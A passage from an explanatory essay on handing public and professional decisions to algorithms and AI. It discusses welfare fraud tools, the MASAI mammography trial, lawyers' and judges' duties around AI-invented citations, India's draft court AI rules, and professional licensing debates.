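A ban avoids the burden and makes supporters show why a system should be adopted, rather than making critics show why it should be removed. Penn's examples are American cities' bans on facial recognition and European workers' right to ignore messages after hours. The argument is strongest where the existing process works tolerably well, and weaker for an office with a two-year backlog or biased caseworkers, since the lack of a better system is already hurting claimants there. The argument for a core of decisions that should not be delegated is about responsibility, and would apply even if automation saved everyone time.

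### When consultation changes nothing

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when the people consulted cannot make anyone act on their views. Plenty of evidence supports this criticism. For example, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the Dutch government introduced SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court later stopped, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's own legal adviser. If official advisers could not change the government's mind, a panel of residents would probably have done no better.

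Good rules can also fail inside an organisation. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a report on that Dutch city's use of algorithms, found that staff applied its guidelines inconsistently, mostly did not follow up on risks, and gave the city council only a broad outline. It recommended improving the register and making ethics assessments less optional.

The Participation Council changed which facts the Smart Check model used, but not whether the city built it. Groot Wassink later stopped the project for reasons close to the council's, though he might have done so without the council once he had seen the pilot's results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. That is a fair reason not to give such a body a veto, since taxpayers and honest applicants waiting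 in a backlog have interests too. But it does not explain why elected councillors also had no vote. They learned of the project in March 2023, a month before the pilot.

Consultation has a better record when someone with power has agreed in advance to respond. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee had to consider the proposal, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A city could apply the same principle to software by having the council vote on a tool's purpose before anyone builds it and publishing in advance which results would end the pilot. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. A vote in 2019 would have cost very little, and councillors could have asked whether the city should look for fraud or for people who had never claimed benefits.

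## How professional practice shapes the handover

When a hospital buys software to read X-rays or a law firm gives its staff a chatbot, the rules of the profession largely determine how much of the work the software may do and who answers for its mistakes. Nobody votes on these decisions, though a city council can vote on a welfare tool.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, inferring what to do about it, and treating it. A profession has jurisdiction when employers, the public and the law accept its claim that only its members may do certain work. Other occupations keep challenging that claim, and of the three steps, inference protects it most. If anyone can look up the right treatment for each diagnosis, an employer can give the work to a clerk or a machine. The Dutch officials who assessed student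 grants lost their work this way after a law replaced their judgement with arithmetic.

Abbott noted that rival occupations often end up sharing disputed work. One may give the other orders, as doctors did to nurses, or only advise it, or the two may divide the tasks. Software can share work with professionals in similar ways. A program that highlights a suspicious shadow on a scan advises the radiologist, while a program that decides which scans a second radiologist reads has taken over a task.

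Suppose only a licensed investigator in the imaginary benefits office could stop a household's payments. An investigator with 120 flagged claims to clear by evening would risk her licence if she signed them unread. If she refused, her manager could not give the claims to an unlicensed temp, so the office would have to clear fewer claims, hire more investigators or get the law changed. But her profession could speed up delegation by deciding that a competent investigator always consults the score.

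| | Doctor | Lawyer | Designer of a scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Licensed doctors | Licensed lawyers, for tasks such as representing clients in court | Anyone |
| Main duty | To the patient | To the client and the court | To the employer or buyer |
| Training | Years of supervised practice | A degree and exams, in many countries with supervised practice | No fixed requirement |
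| Worst professional penalty | Loss of the licence | Loss of the licence | Dismissal, after which she can do the same work elsewhere |
| Grounds for refusing an order | Harm to the patient | Misleading the court, among others | Mostly her own conscience |

A medical licence does not guarantee that a doctor reads the patient's file before making a decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary, but a hurried doctor can still sign a refusal within seconds.

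A duty to the client can also leave other people unprotected. In 2018 a law firm gave an Australian government department draft advice that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for more than another year. The lawyers owed confidentiality to the department, so they could not warn the people receiving the debts.

### When following the machine becomes the safe choice

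A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent member of her profession would have done. English courts have generally accepted any practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, if it is logically defensible. A doctor who follows an algorithmic tool against the usual treatment takes a legal risk while few doctors use it, but the risk shifts to those who ignore the tool once most doctors use it.

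Courts sometimes require a tool before most of a profession has adopted it. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner liable for not supplying working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them either. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that refused to buy a proven diagnostic tool.

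Jurors may give doctors another reason to follow AI advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases. Participants judged a doctor less harshly if she accepted AI advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave her no comparable protection. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

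A radiologist's disagreement with an AI tool reaches a jury only when she wrongly dismisses one of its alarms. If she dismisses a real bleed, the hospital's own records show that the tool flagged it, but nobody sues her over the 50 false alarms she correctly dismissed. She therefore has a reason to act on alarms she thinks are false, which means more scans and biopsies for healthy people. A hospital could reduce this pressure by telling jurors how often the tool raises false alarms.

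Makers of software can be liable as well. A revised EU directive treats software put on sale from 9 December 2026 as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help Marta, the invented borrower whose bank refused her a loan because of somebody else's phone bill.

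### A mammography trial in Sweden

Swedish women aged 40 to 74 get regular invitations to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Radiologists are in short supply, so doctors at Lund University tested whether software could take over part of the reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, their MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

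In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score alone determined whether a scan got a second reader, but radiologists decided, with the program's help, whether to call the woman back for more tests.

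The researchers checked the safety of this arrangement before drawing conclusions about its benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all the women. The last results came in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round,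 or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and recalled only seven more healthy women. Few of the tools in earlier sections performed this well in real use.

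The trial found fewer interval cancers with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, but chance could easily explain the difference. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call the method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly passed that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which makes the result sound clearer than it is.

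Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The difference is statistically significant, but doctors also diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period, even though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Standard reading would probably have found some of these extra cancers at a later round. Others may never have caused the woman any trouble, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Detecting these overdiagnosed cancers raises sensitivity just as detecting dangerous ones does.

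*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is optimistic about the extra cancers found with AI because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This view is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small tumour that has not spread could be a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because if the AI mainly found dangerous cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that researchers still need to study future rounds and cost-effectiveness (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

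Many Swedish regions did not wait for those studies and have already begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Lång says starting is fairly easy, since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. That ease is also a risk, because a clinic may install another version or another company's product, which the trial did not test. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of one program with Swedish radiologists.

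MASAI also helps fill a gap in the research, since hardly any of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. MASAI was designed around such a division, and it saved time because it used software to select which mammograms needed a second reading. However, at least one person read every woman's mammogram, so the trial cannot show whether that reader was necessary. Jessie Gommers, the final paper's lead author, said that the results do not support replacing professionals but might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, according to AJMC's *Change is Coming*.

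ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, hints at whether the remaining radiologist is needed. Two radiologists found 250 cancers among about 55,000 women in Stockholm, and the AI's flags alone would have led to 246. A profession that designs its own trials is unlikely to start by testing its members' replacement. That may be ordinary caution about patients' lives, though here it also suited radiologists' interests. Because radiologists were in short supply, nobody stood to lose a job, so MASAI shows how they test a tool that helps them, but not how they would treat one that threatened their income.

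### Writing down your own answer first

ScreenTrustCAD used the software differently from MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human readings independent, so the AI's result cannot lead a radiologist to dismiss something she saw. It also saves less labour than MASAI's method, because two people still read every scan.

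Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, recommends a similar habit for individual doctors, that of forming their own diagnosis before asking a chatbot for one. Nguyen is mainly worried about trainees. In one large study, only about 5% of chest-pain visits to American emergency departments turned out to be heart attacks or related conditions, so a young doctor has to learn to keep several explanations in mind. She may never acquire that skill if a chatbot always lists the possible explanations for her, though Nguyen offers no trial showing that the habit prevents this.

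Trials of the habit's immediate effects give mixed results. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer or making them wait, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked these designs least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

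The second result suggests that people become attached to an answer once they have written it down. In the formula for review, the habit raises both *r*, the share of wrong answers a reviewer overturns, and *f*, the share of right ones, so it helps most with a mediocre system and may do harm with a very accurate one. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues found that the order made little difference. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 85%, those who saw it second about 82%, and those without it about 75%.

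A better reason for doctors to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's may be that it shows how well they diagnose without help. A hospital could hide the AI's opinion in one case out of ten until the doctor had recorded hers. It could then notice if her unaided ability declined, which neither she nor her manager would otherwise see. Doctors would lose a little time on those cases, and trainees could do it for all of theirs.

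### Lawyers and invented cases

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply when they use AI. State regulators do not have to follow the opinion, because it interprets the association's model rules, which states adopt in their own versions. Under the opinion, a lawyer should have a reasonable understanding of what her tool can do. She also needs the client's informed consent before she enters confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

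Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read every remaining contract herself. But she may not let software alone advise a client or negotiate a claim. Radiologists in the MASAI trial likewise tested the division of work and kept part of it, though one lawyer's sample is a far weaker test than a trial with 100,000 women.

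The opinion's rule on fees affects how fast firms adopt AI. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the hours she has worked. If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from ten hours to two, the client pays for two, and the firm loses most of its fee. The rule protects clients but gives such firms a reason to prefer slow methods. But the opinion also suggests that lawyers might eventually have to use AI tools for some tasks to be competent, much as the tugs' owner had to supply radios.

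Courts enforce the duty to check most visibly when lawyers cite cases that do not exist. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending them when nobody could find them. In an English case decided in June 2025, a solicitor who relied on his client's research cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The court referred him to the regulator and warned that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases may face contempt proceedings.

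A petitioner in Delhi withdrew a case in September 2025 after the other side showed that the petition relied on fabricated authorities, according to NUSRL Ranchi's *From ChatGPT Citations to Constitutional Courts*. The petition had quoted paragraphs 73 and 74 of a judgment with only 27 paragraphs. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered a litigant to pay costs of 50,000 rupees for an unverified submission that showed signs of AI use. Litigants who represent themselves have no professional licence that can be revoked, so courts can punish them only with measures such as costs orders.

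These penalties have not ended the practice, and researchers have catalogued hundreds of similar cases around the world. Invented citations are also the easiest AI errors to catch, because an opponent has every reason to check whether the cited cases exist. Professional discipline works less well against mediocre work, which is harder to spot. If a chatbot summarises a real case slightly wrongly or omits the best argument, the client may lose without anyone noticing the mistake.

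### A law firm that runs on AI

Professional rules can also allow delegation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, starting with a £2 reminder letter. Its system needs the client's approval for each step and does not propose case law, which removes the best-known source of errors. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

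The regulator let software do most of the work but left responsibility with people it can punish and an insurer that can pay, so it did not have to decide whether software can be a solicitor. This may be a better model for routine work than requiring a person to approve each letter, since it gives the solicitors a reason to build a reliable system and not just sign its output.

Many small businesses gain from such a firm, because no lawyer would chase a £400 debt at normal rates. But a solicitor's duty is to her client, who here is the creditor. A £2 letter also makes it worthwhile to pursue people who owe nothing but will pay because they are frightened. Cheap automation that reaches only one side of a dispute can leave the other side worse off than when lawyers were too expensive for both.

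### Judges

Judges have the strongest claim to exclusive jurisdiction, since a constitution usually grants it, and some Indian courts have set firm limits on AI. Kerala's High Court adopted the first formal AI policy of any Indian court in July 2025, according to TaxGuru. Gujarat's High Court followed in April 2026 with a policy that barred judges from using AI in their decisions and reasoning. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* reports that any violation counts as misconduct.

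When a trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented, the Supreme Court held that this too was misconduct and not merely a mistaken decision, according to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*. An appeal court simply corrects a mistaken decision, but a judge can lose her post for misconduct.

In June 2026 the AI committee of the Supreme Court of India published draft national rules for comment, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. On 1 October the chief justice, Surya Kant, still described them as a draft, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Under the draft, an official who makes a decision with AI's help is solely accountable for it and cannot blame an opaque model or a false output. The official must take reasonable care to verify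 the AI's output, but may skip this if she records her reasons in writing.

The draft forbids courts to score people for risk at all, including when a judge decides on bail or weighs a witness's credibility, and no authority may relax the ban. It would rule out the tools that American judges use and any Indian trial of such a tool like the one in Wisconsin. About three-quarters of India's prisoners are awaiting trial, so a tool that achieved even part of the New York simulation's reduction in jailing could free many people. But a model trained on Indian police records might also reproduce the caste and religious prejudices in them, and nobody has shown that the American results would carry over. The ban protects defendants from a bad tool, but it also prevents India from finding out whether a good one exists.

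Elsewhere the draft favours automation. It sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. It also treats case scheduling as administrative work, so officials need not check each output once the court's AI secretariat has certified the tool as reliable. But if the software delays a prisoner's bail hearing by three weeks, he spends those weeks in custody without a judge having ruled on it.

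Much depends on audits that the courts may not be able to carry out. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* cites a February 2026 report which found that Indian courts' adoption of AI had been largely ad hoc and poorly documented, and led by enthusiastic individuals rather than institutions. Australia's highest court, the High Court, has chosen a lighter approach. Its 2026 policy for judges and staff, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out risks, suggests ways to reduce them, and requires any use of AI to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. This leaves more to each judge's sense of duty, which may be enough in a court with seven judges but not in a system with thousands.

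### Designers without a licence

An analyst who sets a threshold in a benefits office may affect more people in a year than a judge does in a whole career. She needs no licence to do it, and she owes the affected households nothing beyond what general law requires. Attempts to make such work a licensed profession have attracted little interest. American states began to offer a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

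The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, has opposed licensing and relies on a code of ethics. The 2018 version makes the public good the central concern of computing work. It asks members to evaluate a system's risks thoroughly and to take special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but most programmers are not members, and expelled members can keep working as programmers.

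The ACM code may also have little influence on those who read it. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the code answered much like those who had not seen it. The study tested the effect of reading the code once, not of training for years in a profession that takes it seriously. Medical students, for example, learn ethics from watching senior doctors refuse to do things as well as from an oath.

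Documentation is a more modest tool. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short reports on what a model is for, how well it works for different groups, and where it fails. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar "datasheets" for training data. A benefits office could learn from a card that a vendor had never tested its model on self-employed people. But Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) found that only about 32,000 of the roughly 75,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had a card. Developers often left empty the sections on limitations and evaluation, which sellers are most reluctant to write even though buyers need them most.

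Outside auditors could check such claims if they are independent. Pymetrics, a recruitment company whose hiring games many employers shared, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software, and four of the eight people who wrote the resulting 2021 paper worked for pymetrics. The audit broadly confirmed that the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them, as it had promised. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found positions that failed the rule for Black applicants. Both findings can be true because the people on whom the company tested its models were not the real applicants. Pymetrics had a say in what the audit examined, and the findings reassured more people than they should have.

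Financial auditing had the same weakness until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had also sold it consulting services. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms and banned the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In 2025, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a much smaller step for AI in her bill AB 1405. As introduced, the bill would make auditors enrol with a state agency before performing any AI audit that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by an enrolled auditor.

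A benefits office could use the registry to check who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone has complained about them, but not whether they are competent, since enrolment requires no exam. Enrolment would also apply only where another law requires an audit, and few do. Still, a registry would let a state record misconduct, and medical licensing boards began with little more than a list of names.

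### Refusing together

The people who build AI don't need a professional licence, but they can still refuse work as a group. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Other companies took over, and Maven grew into the targeting system that the Pentagon used in the 2026 Iran war. The Google employees' refusal did not bind engineers elsewhere, whereas a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution is following a professional code that applies to all doctors.

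Scarce skills can give employees great power over their own company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success. The episode shows that collective refusal can work, but the employees used it to defeat the board that was meant to protect the public.

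AI employees have also appealed to people outside their companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Employees acted collectively again in July 2026 with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Since January 2026, California law has protected some staff at the largest developers who report catastrophic dangers, but it would not cover an analyst who reports that a welfare model wrongly flags single mothers. Letters can draw attention, but they create no duty for the people who sign them or for those who later take their jobs.

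### Whom professions serve

In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes four principles, the first of which is that AI should support professionals rather than replace them. Much professional work, such as teaching a child or treating a dying patient, has no agreed measure of success, so someone must keep judging what the goal should be. Professionals also owe duties to the people they serve, and because there are so many professionals, no single company can dictate how a whole country teaches or heals. He thinks replacing them with software would move that power to the firms that own the software.

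In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind describe a "grand bargain" in which society grants professionals exclusive rights in return for reliable and affordable expertise. They argue that professionals have not kept their side, since most people cannot afford good lawyers or doctors. Patients want to be healthy, and a tenant with a leaking roof wants the landlord to fix it; doctors and lawyers are means to those results. If technology can provide the same results to a high standard at low cost, the Susskinds see little reason to protect the old occupations.

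There is good evidence that professional restrictions raise prices and reduce access to services. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Only some American states require nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, to work under a doctor. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that the tighter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16% and did not reduce infant mortality. Professional standards have also excluded people. After an influential 1910 report on medical training, five of America's seven Black medical schools closed.

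But nurse practitioners have their own licences. The Susskinds' argument is weaker for providers who have no duty to anyone. The American company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the Federal Trade Commission, had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. The company settled for $193,000. Society deals with unlicensed experts by waiting until they mislead enough customers for a general regulator to act.

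Pasquale explains why people should want accountable professionals where they already have them, but not what a tenant who has never been able to afford one should do. He also assumes that professionals use AI well, though many of the doctors and judges in earlier sections would have done better to follow the algorithm. If a profession has tested a division of labour between its members and AI on outcomes that matter to the public, as in the MASAI trial, there is some reason to trust its control over the work. Without such evidence, a profession's claim that only its members can be trusted with the work deserves the same suspicion as a vendor's claim of accuracy.

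A third position is to keep professional licences but change what they cover. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, so a licence can no longer certify that the holder did the thinking. The law still requires a doctor to sign the prescription or a lawyer to sign the brief, and their fees stay high even though a model may have done most of the work. Legislators could license people for particular ways of working with AI, just as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. They could also make licence holders strictly liable for AI output they sign, or have auditors certify the whole process.

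Strict liability would change behaviour most. A doctor who has to pay damages for every error she signs will not sign 300,000 refusals after spending 1.2 seconds on each. But she will need insurance, and an insurer who cannot tell how often the software fails will charge a lot or refuse to cover it, so patients who were waiting for a cheaper service may not get it. Licences for particular ways of working would take longer to set up but would suit the benefits office better. Its investigators would have to show that they can catch this system's errors in files where the correct answer is known. The analyst who sets the system's threshold would also need a licence, so if she refused to set one she thought unsafe, the office could not give the job to an unlicensed colleague.
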